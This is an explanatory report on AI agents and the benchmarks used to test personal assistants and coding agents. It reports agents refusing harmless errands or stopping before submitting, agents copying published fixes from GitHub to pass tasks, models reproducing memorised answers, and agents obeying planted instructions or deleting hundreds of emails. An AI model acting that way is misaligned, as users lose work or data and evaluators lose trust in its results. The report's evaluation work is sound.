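# AI agents that write software, make decisions and learn from people: the claims and the evidence

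## What an AI agent is and how one is tested

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions in software, such as searching files, editing a program or sending an email, instead of only answering questions. It is built around an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. The model works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it marks the task as finished. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that 24 of them came out, or gained major agent features, in 2024 and 2025.

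The word "agent" has no settled meaning, as the survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which doesn't specify how the system works inside. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts even a question-answering system as an agent, provided that someone has delegated the answering and checks the answers. Staufer and colleagues use a much narrower definition. To enter their index, a system had to make at least three tool calls on its own, have permission to change things on a computer, accept a goal without step-by-step instructions and cope with new kinds of task. The loop definition falls somewhere between these, and is practical because anyone who can see how the software runs can tell whether a product meets it.

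A chatbot answers a question and waits. If the answer contains instructions, the person carries them out. An automated workflow does act, but it follows a path that a programmer laid down in advance. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes workflows from agents by what directs the steps. Predefined code directs a workflow, even if that code calls a language model at several points, whereas in an agent the model decides what to do next. A workflow for rescheduling appointments might extract a date from an email, look up the next free slot and send a template reply. It may do this well a thousand times and then fail when a clinic writes back that the dentist has retired, because nobody wrote a branch for that. An agent can improvise in that situation. However, agents cost more and respond more slowly, and their errors compound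 from step to step, so Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest arrangement that does the job. Many products combine workflows and agents. Of the 30 systems in Staufer and colleagues' index, 13 are business platforms, which typically embed agent steps inside a workflow.

### The loop on one small task

A language model by itself only turns text or images into text. It acts through a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs the loop. A tool is a function that the model can call through the harness, such as a calendar search. Some harnesses also offer computer use, where the agent operates ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The context window is the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once.

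Policy Horizons Canada (2025), a government foresight body, imagined a future assistant that compares two friends' calendars, books a restaurant and orders a car. For a smaller task of the same kind, suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's dentist appointment to any morning next week.

1. Read the request. The harness assembles a context from the user's sentence, the date, the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool. From this the model produces a structured request to search the calendar for Thursday.
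2. Call the calendar tool. The harness, not the model, runs the search. It adds what comes back to the context: a dentist entry at 3 p.m., with the clinic's email address.
3. Read the result. The model runs again on the longer context and asks for next week's mornings. Tuesday and Wednesday are free.
4. Send the message. The model drafts an email that offers the clinic both mornings, and the mail tool returns the word "sent".
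5. Check. Nothing has moved yet. When the clinic replies with Wednesday at 9, the harness starts the loop again, the model changes the calendar entry, and a second search confirms that the old entry is gone.
6. Stop. The model writes a closing message to the user with no tool request in it, which the harness treats as the end. Most harnesses also cap the number of steps, in case the model never gets there.

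An agent that stopped after step 4 and reported success would have done nearly all the work but left the user with the wrong appointment. Xu and colleagues describe this as a difference in persistence between work that ends when the agent delivers its result and work that stays open until other people have answered.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the loop in mathematical notation. At each step the system has a state *s*, meaning everything it has stored so far. The harness selects a part of it, *c(s)*, to show the model. The model then draws an action *a* from a probability distribution, π(*a* | *c(s)*), the environment returns an observation, and the harness uses the action and observation to update the state. Because the action is drawn at random, the same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the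 next. The model keeps no memory of its own between steps, so at step 4 it has the clinic's address only because the harness left it in the context. Harnesses differ in what they do when the history outgrows the context window. Of the three compared on programming tasks in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt, while Claude Code and OpenCode compress the history and continue.

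The model gets its abilities earlier, in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages. In pre-training, the model practises prediction on billions or trillions of examples (for text, which word or fragment comes next), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, when a prediction is wrong. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from people who say which answers they prefer, or from an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program runs. Such checks are easy to make for code and mathematics but not for tasks like writing a tactful email, which is one reason to expect agents to be better at some kinds of work than at others.

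### Degrees of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role. An operator handles the rescheduling and asks the agent only to draft the email. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant lets the agent plan and act but tells it which mornings suit. An approver hears from the agent only before risky steps, which might include sending the email, and an observer can only watch. Such scales are older than AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work.

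A single autonomy level combines separate questions: who sets the goal, who approves each action and who checks the result. A user might specify the goal in detail, approve no individual actions and then inspect everything at the end. These arrangements can change without any change to the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A designer can require even a very capable agent to get approval for every click, or let a weak one do simple sums unsupervised.

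The harness can also lower an agent's autonomy, though less visibly. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) contrasts an open instruction, which leaves the agent to discover a method, with a detailed pipeline, which only requires it to carry out and adapt a method the pipeline's designers found. An agent given the pipeline is less autonomous but can produce better results.

### Three claims and what would count as evidence

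Feng and colleagues recall that the earliest grand visions of AI included agents that learn people's preferences and act on their behalf. Today that vision involves three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

One claim is that agents write software. Taken strictly, it means that a person describes a program or a change in ordinary words and receives working code without a programmer's help. It would count in favour if the agent's code passed tests hidden from it and the project's maintainers accepted the code without repairs. It would count against the claim if maintainers rejected or rewrote code that had passed its tests, or if a programmer had to divide up the task and correct the agent along the way. Passing tests is not enough to settle the matter. Anthropic calls human review crucial to whether a solution fits the wider system, even for agents whose code passes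 automated tests.

Agents are also supposed to make decisions, meaning choices that their instructions leave open. Choosing between a Tuesday and a Wednesday slot is trivial; deciding whether to pay a surcharge for an earlier one is less so. The claim gains support if the agent's choices turn out as well as a competent person's would with the same information, and if they stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options. It loses support if the choices change with the wording, if a simple rule does better, or if the agent hands every important choice back to the user.

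The claim that agents learn from human actions can mean two things. Developers can train a model on records of what people did so that it copies them (behaviour cloning), or an agent can improve after its release by watching the person it works for. The test of the first is whether the trained model handles situations that its records did not contain. To test the second, one could let an agent watch a user deal with twenty rescheduling requests, then give a fresh set in a new session to that agent and to an identical one that had watched nothing. If the first agent did better and kept its advantage for weeks, that would be evidence of learning, but an advantage that disappeared as soon as the harness cleared the context would show only that the agent could follow examples still in its context.

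### How a benchmark works

Testers compare agents using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. Each attempt at a task is a trial, the full record of what the agent wrote and did is the transcript, and the final state of the environment is the outcome. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, applies the scoring rule. The success rate is the share of trials that pass. For the dentist task, a tester might write a hundred rescheduling requests, build a simulated calendar and clinic for each, and have a program inspect the calendar when the agent stops. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, has 500 tasks based on problem reports from public software projects. The agent succeeds if its code change makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

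What a score measures depends on the choice of tasks. If every simulated clinic answers within a minute and always has a free slot, a high score is weak evidence of how an agent would perform with real clinics. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, note that a result may carry over to new tasks built the same way and still not represent real-world use. Some tasks are also faulty. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found tests that required a script to be in a particular location that was not given in the instructions. Testers also choose how hard the tasks are, and some grade difficulty by how long a human expert needs, which is the basis of the measure called the time horizon.

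Researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, it often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, six leading models in one standard harness scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other, while changing the harness moved one model's score by 9.5 points. Liu and Han also ran the same model in the same harness a second time, a control that most such comparisons lack. Across seven models and 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. Larger effects appeared only in particular pairings of model and harness. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another.

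Liu and Han's study has the better design, though all three of its harnesses are production software that works well for programming. The gaps of 34 points and more that Zhang and colleagues cite come from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compared a specialised programming harness with a generalist one that had to serve several benchmarks. Those two harnesses differ much more than Liu and Han's do. Swapping one good harness for another usually seems to matter little, but a poor fit can matter a great deal. In either case, the score reflects both the model and the harness. Hardy and colleagues estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably benchmarks rank what they compare. For complete systems of model and harness, the figure was 0.94 to 0.99. For models alone it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised it by no more than about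 0.10. Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

Scoring rules can be too lenient or too strict. A rule based only on the transcript would pass an agent that announces a new appointment, even if the clinic has none on file. A rule based on the outcome avoids this but may be too narrow. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Rules can also miss shortcuts. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects' code. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

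An agent's score depends on how many attempts it gets and whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and every time with probability *p*^*k*. At *p* = 0.75 and three tries, that gives 98% and 42%. The 98% figure is relevant to a programmer who can pick the one version that works, and the 42% figure to a patient who needs every appointment booked correctly. An average over many tasks doesn't show how consistent the agent is on each task. A success rate of 50% may belong to an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks, or to one that solves each task half the time.

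Small benchmarks are noisy for the same reason. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Some of the improvements developers have published for their harnesses are smaller than that.

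## What personal assistants are expected to do and how often they succeed

Developers now use the phrase "personal assistant" for an agent that would handle a task and the problems that come with it. When moving a dentist appointment, for example, it would notice that the new slot clashes with a school pickup, ask before accepting a cancellation fee, and follow up a month later if the clinic still hadn't sent a refund. Testers can split this expectation into five parts: finishing errands on real websites, working across a person's accounts, following a matter for weeks, acting without being asked when that is useful, and stopping where the user would object.

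Developers already claim to offer some version of most of what personal assistants are expected to do. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model of that name, OpenAI says the model can take over chores such as filling out online forms, organising a calendar and drafting summaries in email. OpenAI also says that the model asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply, and waits for the user on consequential decisions. On long jobs, the model can keep notes that survive when its context window fills up, which OpenAI describes as an experimental feature of Codex, its own harness. OpenAI adds an automatic reviewer and a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation in both Codex and ChatGPT Work, another of its agent products.

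Personal assistants built on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source harness, can offer help without being asked. The harness has a "heartbeat" mechanism that periodically starts the loop without a request, so that the agent can look through the user's accounts and recommend something. *Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark discussed below, copies this mechanism.

### Errands on live websites

Errands on websites are awkward to test because they usually end with an action that can't be undone, such as ordering lunch. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested agents on 144 live websites and blocked only the last step. For each of 153 tasks, a person first did the errand and identified the one request to the website that would place the order or submit the form. When an agent sends that request, a browser extension records what the agent filled in and stops the request from reaching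 the site. A language model then compares the agent's run with the person's and gives a pass or a fail.

The tasks are ordinary. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agents' benchmark results, quotes three: order one Pad Thai to the home address with the note "no peanuts", find a one-bedroom apartment in downtown Toronto for under $3,500 a month and apply for it, and apply for the top-ranked job in a search for senior software engineers.

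Zhang and colleagues ran eight models, all in the OpenClaw harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest pass rate at 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 26.1%, while GPT-5.4 passed 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model solved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, but when human reviewers regraded its runs and those of GPT-5.4, the pass rates were only one or two percentage points higher.

Some runs failed because websites blocked automated visitors or because the agent refused a harmless request on safety grounds. For six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the final confirmation page, but the agent never pressed the button. GPT-5.4 tended to end its runs early, after an average of 13 tool calls, compared with 42 for Qwen 3.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs were longer than its successful ones (a median of 120 tool calls against 64), often because the agent kept retrying actions that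 could not work.

Some of these failures don't reflect a lack of skill. An agent that hesitates before clicking "Place order" is showing the caution that OpenAI advertises for consequential decisions. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because the user had already asked for the order, which seems right for a meal but less clearly right for a rental application. Finishing the task and being cautious can conflict, so training an agent to be more careful may well lower its ClawBench score. The agent is also not at fault when a website blocks software, although the user's task remains undone. In one respect the test is easier than real use, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that require a code sent to a phone, a government ID or a payment they couldn't safely intercept.

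A newer version of the benchmark measures separately whether an agent reaches the final submit button and whether it fills in the form correctly. The difference matters because submitting an order with the wrong delivery address is arguably worse than not submitting one. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard describes 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms. As of May 2026 it had one entry, a model listed as Owl Alpha. The model sent the right kind of final request in 63 of the 130 tasks, but the judge confirmed the content in only 24 of those, or 18% of all tasks.

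In June 2026, the highest score on the original tasks in Steel.dev's table was still 33.3%. Both tables predate GPT-6 and the current Claude models, so the figure applies to agents from early 2026.

### Working across a person's accounts

ClawBench mostly gives the agent the information it needs, but a real assistant has to find it among old emails, receipts and calendar entries, some out of date. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built *ShellBench* around that problem. They took 10,456,576 requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share for research, grouped similar ones, and had a model describe a typical scenario for each of 233 groups. Developers then turned the scenarios into 100 tasks. The typical workspace holds 188 files, such as saved web pages, chat logs, spreadsheets and, in some tasks, phishing emails. Agents work through the command line and simulated applications,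 without using the live web.

A grader checks most attempts against a list of 5 to 13 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), the launch post of 24 November, reported results for 12 models and 53,100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra led with 62.5%, averaged over five harnesses, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. A December revision extended the study to 19 models and 84,600 attempts, and the top three stayed the same. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8%, but it had the best score of any model at the highest effort setting, 66.4%, and reached 70.0% in a harness called Pi.

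The OpenClaw Foundation, which led the study, also maintains one of the five harnesses. There is little sign that this biased the results, since OpenClaw came third and less than 3 points separated the best harness average from the worst.

In one ShellBench task that an agent failed, a user named Zainab wants a single restaurant for tonight. She wants a short note that names it, rules out the close alternatives, and lists the files the agent used to work out the budget and timing. Her computer has 180 files. The agent can learn from a group chat that four people are coming, that Priya can't eat shellfish (including shrimp paste), that Nathan can't eat sesame, and that the group wants to keep to its usual spending. Zainab leaves Shoreditch at 6.20 and has to be back online by 8.45.

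Several restaurants look possible. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open until ten, but an email from that afternoon reports that it has been hired for a private event. Baan Thai has a table at 7.15, but at its Battersea branch. Its Bloomsbury branch uses shrimp paste in its curries. Kesar Kitchen in Clerkenwell has confirmed a table for four at 7.15, has noted both allergies, and accepts a voucher that reduces the bill to the usual amount.

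The agents chose the right restaurant, Kesar Kitchen, in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. The grader also required the note to name five records: the chat, the travel calendar, the spreadsheet of past bills, the booking confirmation and the voucher list. Of the 626 failed attempts, 518 failed only on that criterion. In one recorded run, Claude Opus 5.5 picked the right restaurant but left out two of the five records.

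Whether those 518 attempts failed is debatable. Each would have given Zainab a perfectly good dinner, but she did ask for the files, and without them she can't check the budget except by repeating the search. However, she asked only for the files behind the "decisive" decision on budget and timing, and a sensible person might have named three. Dropping the criterion would raise the pass rate on this task from 26% to 87%. Criteria about naming sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks, so ShellBench probably understates how often agents get the substance of a request right. It better measures how often a user could take the answer exactly as delivered.

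*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from ClawBench, uses working imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack, and compares the state of each database before and after the agent's work. Given notes on how to operate each service and a set of general rules, agents succeeded at 39–64% of ordinary tasks. No model completed one seemingly routine task, preparing a new on-call rota, under any of the 33 combinations of model, harness and instructions. For that task, the agent has to read the schedule in Docs, check the calendar for holidays, find the agreed swaps in Slack and post the result.

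Newer models do better on work of this kind. AutomationBench has 600 business workflows across 47 simulated applications, with misleading records mixed in. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on it, compared with 18.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Following a matter and acting unasked

In the dentist example, the agent had to wait for the clinic's reply and then resume the task. Few benchmarks include any waiting. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) comes closer than most, because its testers send new emails and chat messages while the agent is working. Its 108 tasks span desktop programs and 31 imitation websites, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

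One task is an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial, work out the correct amount from messy receipts and trace the order through email and a bank account. Partway through, an email arrives that changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can't resolve alone, so it has to ask a simulated user, who answers from a fixed stock of knowledge.

At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Agents lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, and spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. They seldom failed because they clicked on the wrong thing. Since they can overlook an email during an afternoon's work, there is reason to doubt that they can handle longer tasks, such as a refund that takes six weeks.

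*Claw-Anything*, from May 2026, uses a language model to simulate more than three months of a person's life, event by event, including irrelevant and contradictory events. These events leave records in email, calendars, social platforms and other services. The average task involves about 10 services and comes with roughly 190,000 words of records. In some of the 200 tasks, the user asks for nothing, and the agent has to find something worth recommending. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 34.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 31.8%.

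These numbers are weaker evidence about the third and fourth parts of the expectation than they first appear. The agent receives all three months of history at once, so it never has to decide in March what to write down for May, or how often to check on a clinic that hasn't replied. The 34.5% also mixes requested and unrequested help, so it doesn't show how often users would welcome an agent's suggestions rather than find them annoying.

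*Claw-Anything* also reports training Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, on 1,500 successful runs from environments that the same software had generated for other imaginary people. Its score rose from 9.8% to 33.5%, nearly level with GPT-5.5. The model may have become a better assistant, but it may also have learned patterns in the generated environments, such as where the relevant email tends to be. Testing the trained model on real people's records would help to separate the two explanations.

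### Stopping where the user would object

OpenAI tested its models on an internal set of computer-use tasks that it selected to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the automatic reviewer switched on, the rates fell to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol.

The ShellBench results look worse, though they measure different things. In November, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety criterion, according to *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026). The figure was 17.1% in the December revision, which included more models. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, 9.4%, and GLM-5.3 Flash had the highest, 26.1%. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% still failed on safety.

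The "safety" criteria cover a wide range of mistakes. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or a premature release of funds. In a reply to a clinic, 19% broke a rule against offering appointment times that clashed with work or a family commitment. In another task, the agent's plan didn't properly cover a child's school pickup in 76% of attempts, though an agent could fail this criterion just by not mentioning the pickup. No child was actually left at school, and Koc and colleagues point out that their results don't measure how severe or how likely any harm would be.

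The grading of these criteria is also not very reliable. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test. Human annotators who regraded a sample without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on about 90% of all criteria. On the safety criteria, they agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, so many of the reported violations may be false alarms. However, passes are far more common than fails, so even a small share of missed violations could offset the false alarms, and the true violation rate could be above or below 17%.

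Li and colleagues focused on actions that do lasting damage, such as forwarding confidential figures, deleting protected emails or obeying an instruction planted in a document. On their safety tasks, an agent scores zero for doing nothing and below zero for doing harm. Agents given the full set of notes and rules took unsafe actions at rates of 7–33%. Among the five best models in the OpenClaw harness, those that completed more work were not consistently safer. In ShellBench, stronger models mostly had fewer safety failures, with Gemini 4 Carbon as the main exception. The results may differ because many of ShellBench's safety criteria reward noticing a relevant fact, which also makes an agent better at the task.

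Telling the agent what not to do only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the harness compressed a long history to fit the context window and lost the user's safety instruction. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails.

### Why the scores differ so much

OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks. Most of this gap comes from differences in scoring. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. The full-completion rate is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of credit it earns. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%.

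An agent that completes a share *f* of the tasks and has a partial score of *P* earns an average credit of (*P* − *f*) / (1 − *f*) on the unfinished tasks. For Claude Opus 4.8 that is (0.548 − 0.206) / 0.794, or 43%. The table applies this formula to later results that Steel.dev had collected by late November 2026. Snorkel AI and Simular, which ran some of the tests, helped to create the benchmark.

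| System | Who ran the test | Partial score | Full completion | Credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on tasks that need no internet | 72.6% | not reported | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | 51% |
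| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | the benchmark's authors | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |

Judging by the systems near it in the table, GPT-6 Astra probably completes about a third of the tasks. Ranking systems by partial score doesn't always give the same order as ranking them by full completion. Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but finishes fewer tasks. Steel.dev ranks systems by partial score, whereas Epoch AI, a research institute that also tracks benchmarks, charts full completion, so the same agent can look close to perfect on one site and mediocre on the other. Partial credit is the more sensitive measure for researchers who want to see whether models are improving, but someone who needs an expense claim filed gets very little from half a claim and may have to spend extra time finding out which half is missing.

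OpenAI estimates from a simulation of response times that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person takes a median of about 96 minutes, although that figure covers the whole benchmark and not only the tasks that work offline.

The benchmarks also differ in whether an attempt must be safe to pass. OSWorld 2.0 has a safety audit with eight checks, but the results don't affect the completion score, according to Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page. ShellBench does require safety for a pass. Across all its models, 42.9% of attempts passed, and about 48% would have passed on correctness alone.

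The length of the work and the number of things to keep track of seem to affect a test's difficulty more than whether its websites are live or simulated. Live sites do add obstacles, and OSWorld 2.0 uses imitation sites partly to avoid anti-bot blocks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 8–9% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, compared with 33.3% of ClawBench's errands on live sites.

Scores also depend heavily on how old the models are. On OSWorld 2.0, the share of tasks fully completed rose from 8–9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 20.6% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 31.4% with Claude Opus 5, though changes to the tasks and grading between the June and August releases make the comparison less exact. The ClawBench and *Claw-Anything* scores all come from models that were available by May 2026, some released in 2025. Current models would very likely do better on both, but it is hard to guess how much better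 they would do on ClawBench, because a smarter agent doesn't necessarily get past a website that blocks software.

The choice of harness affects scores less than the choice of model. In ShellBench, moving a model between the five harnesses changed its score by a median of 8.3 points, while the gap between the best and worst models in a given harness had a median of 47.9. Among the top few models, however, the harness can matter more than the model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 64.7% in Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code, a bigger difference than any between the five leading models' averages. The effort setting can matter even more. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 50.5% at its lowest setting and 66.4% at its highest. ShellBench's main figures average over three settings, whereas OpenAI's announcement gives the best score at any setting, which makes its models look better by comparison.

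### What people use assistants for

In October 2026, Meta told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, its assistant, within six weeks of launch. Shopping was the most common use, and people often connected their email and calendars. Koc and colleagues rightly cite these figures as evidence of demand, but the figures do not measure how many errands Muse finished or how many people were still using it a month later.

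The 10 million requests behind ShellBench show what users want from their assistants. Koc and colleagues used the requests to design tasks but didn't measure how often the original assistants had succeeded, and they can't release the requests for privacy reasons. OpenAI's announcement includes testimonials from customers, including the legal software company Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street. These testimonials concern professional work, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish, so they don't show how often personal assistants succeed.

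The benchmark scores also do not apply directly to the products most people have. Faisal notes that the ShellBench team did not test models inside consumer apps such as Muse and Claude Duet. The team did test two of Meta's Muse Wonder models in other companies' harnesses, where they averaged 47.4% and 39.7%. Meta's own harness might raise or lower those scores, and Koc and colleagues list it as a candidate for a future comparison. Even that comparison would provide little evidence about shopping, because ShellBench has no live shops.

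## How well agents write software without a programmer

Software is easier to score than restaurant bookings or expense claims, but "coding" covers at least four kinds of work. Completing a line means predicting what a programmer is about to type, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Fixing a reported bug means finding its cause in an existing program and changing the code. Building an application from a description means making the design choices the description leaves open. Maintaining a system means keeping it working for years while its users, its data and the software it depends on all change.

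Line completion doesn't need an agent, and the tests cover the other three kinds of work unevenly. SWE-bench and most of its successors, including SWE-bench Pro, DeepSWE and FrontierCode, measure changes to existing code. Vibe Code Bench measures building new software, and some of Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks amount to writing a small program. None of these tests measures maintenance, because each attempt ends when the agent submits its code. FrontierCode comes closest, since its graders mark down code that would be awkward to change later.

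### How SWE-bench works

Each SWE-bench task comes from the repository (the stored code and its history) of one of 12 open-source Python projects. Someone filed an issue, which is a report of a fault or a request for a change. A developer then wrote a fix, and the project's maintainers merged it into the main code. The benchmark restores the code to its state just before that fix.

1. The agent receives the old code and the text of the issue. One issue from Django, a framework for building websites, complains that the login code queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username.
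2. The agent searches the code, edits it and runs any checks it likes, but it can't see the tests that will decide its score.
3. It hands in a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The human fix for the Django issue adds two lines that stop the login early if the username or password is missing.
4. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed on the old code, along with those that already passed.
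5. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes. Nobody reads the code.

The first version of SWE-bench appeared in 2023. OpenAI then had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems and released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. In early 2025, the leading models solved 40–52% of these. By February 2026, the record had reached 80.9%. *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026), an overview by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June and that the independent tester Vals AI obtained the same figure.

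### Faulty tests and remembered answers

If OpenAI's own audit is right, an honest score of 95% should not have been possible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a code-checking tool, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix with a different function name fails. Other tests covered features that were not in the issue. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single fault, but its tests check that three have been fixed.

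A system that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 failed 25 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. The auditors may have been too harsh, or the model may have worked out from the surrounding code what the tests would require. It may also have seen the answers in training, since the projects are public and developers train models on public code.

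OpenAI found signs of such contamination in all three of the newer models it tested. Given a fragment of the Django issue about usernames, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human fix. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue and the fix, including the line numbers. On another Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1. Claude Fable 5 came out after this audit, so the audit doesn't show how much of the 95% came from memory.

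The 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI's engineers counted are already 16% of the benchmark, and they didn't look at the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged the original fix in every case. That shows the original fix was good, but not that the tests would accept a different good fix, which OpenAI's engineers did check.

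OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the same thing happened to it faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of these faults make the benchmark too easy. Engineers judged that in 9.4% of tasks, the tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass.

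SWE-bench Pro also has 276 tasks from private commercial code, which models are much less likely to have seen. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on the public tasks and 43.4% on the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% and 47.1%. The scores could be lower on the private tasks because the models remember some of the public ones or because the private tasks are harder, and the two drops differ too much to show which. Both models predate June 2026 and were run in a standard harness, which tends to give lower scores than developers' own harnesses.

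### Scores on harder tests

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has replaced an older version on which most leading models scored around 90%. In one task in the new version, the agent has to rebuild part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, so that it compares certain networks at least 5,000 times faster than the original and still gives the same answers. The instructions specify what the agent may leave out and how the grader will check the result.

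The table combines scores from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, and SWE-2 is its own model.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | – | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 74.1% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
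| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% | 67.4% | 50.9% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% | 72.7% | 47.5% | – |
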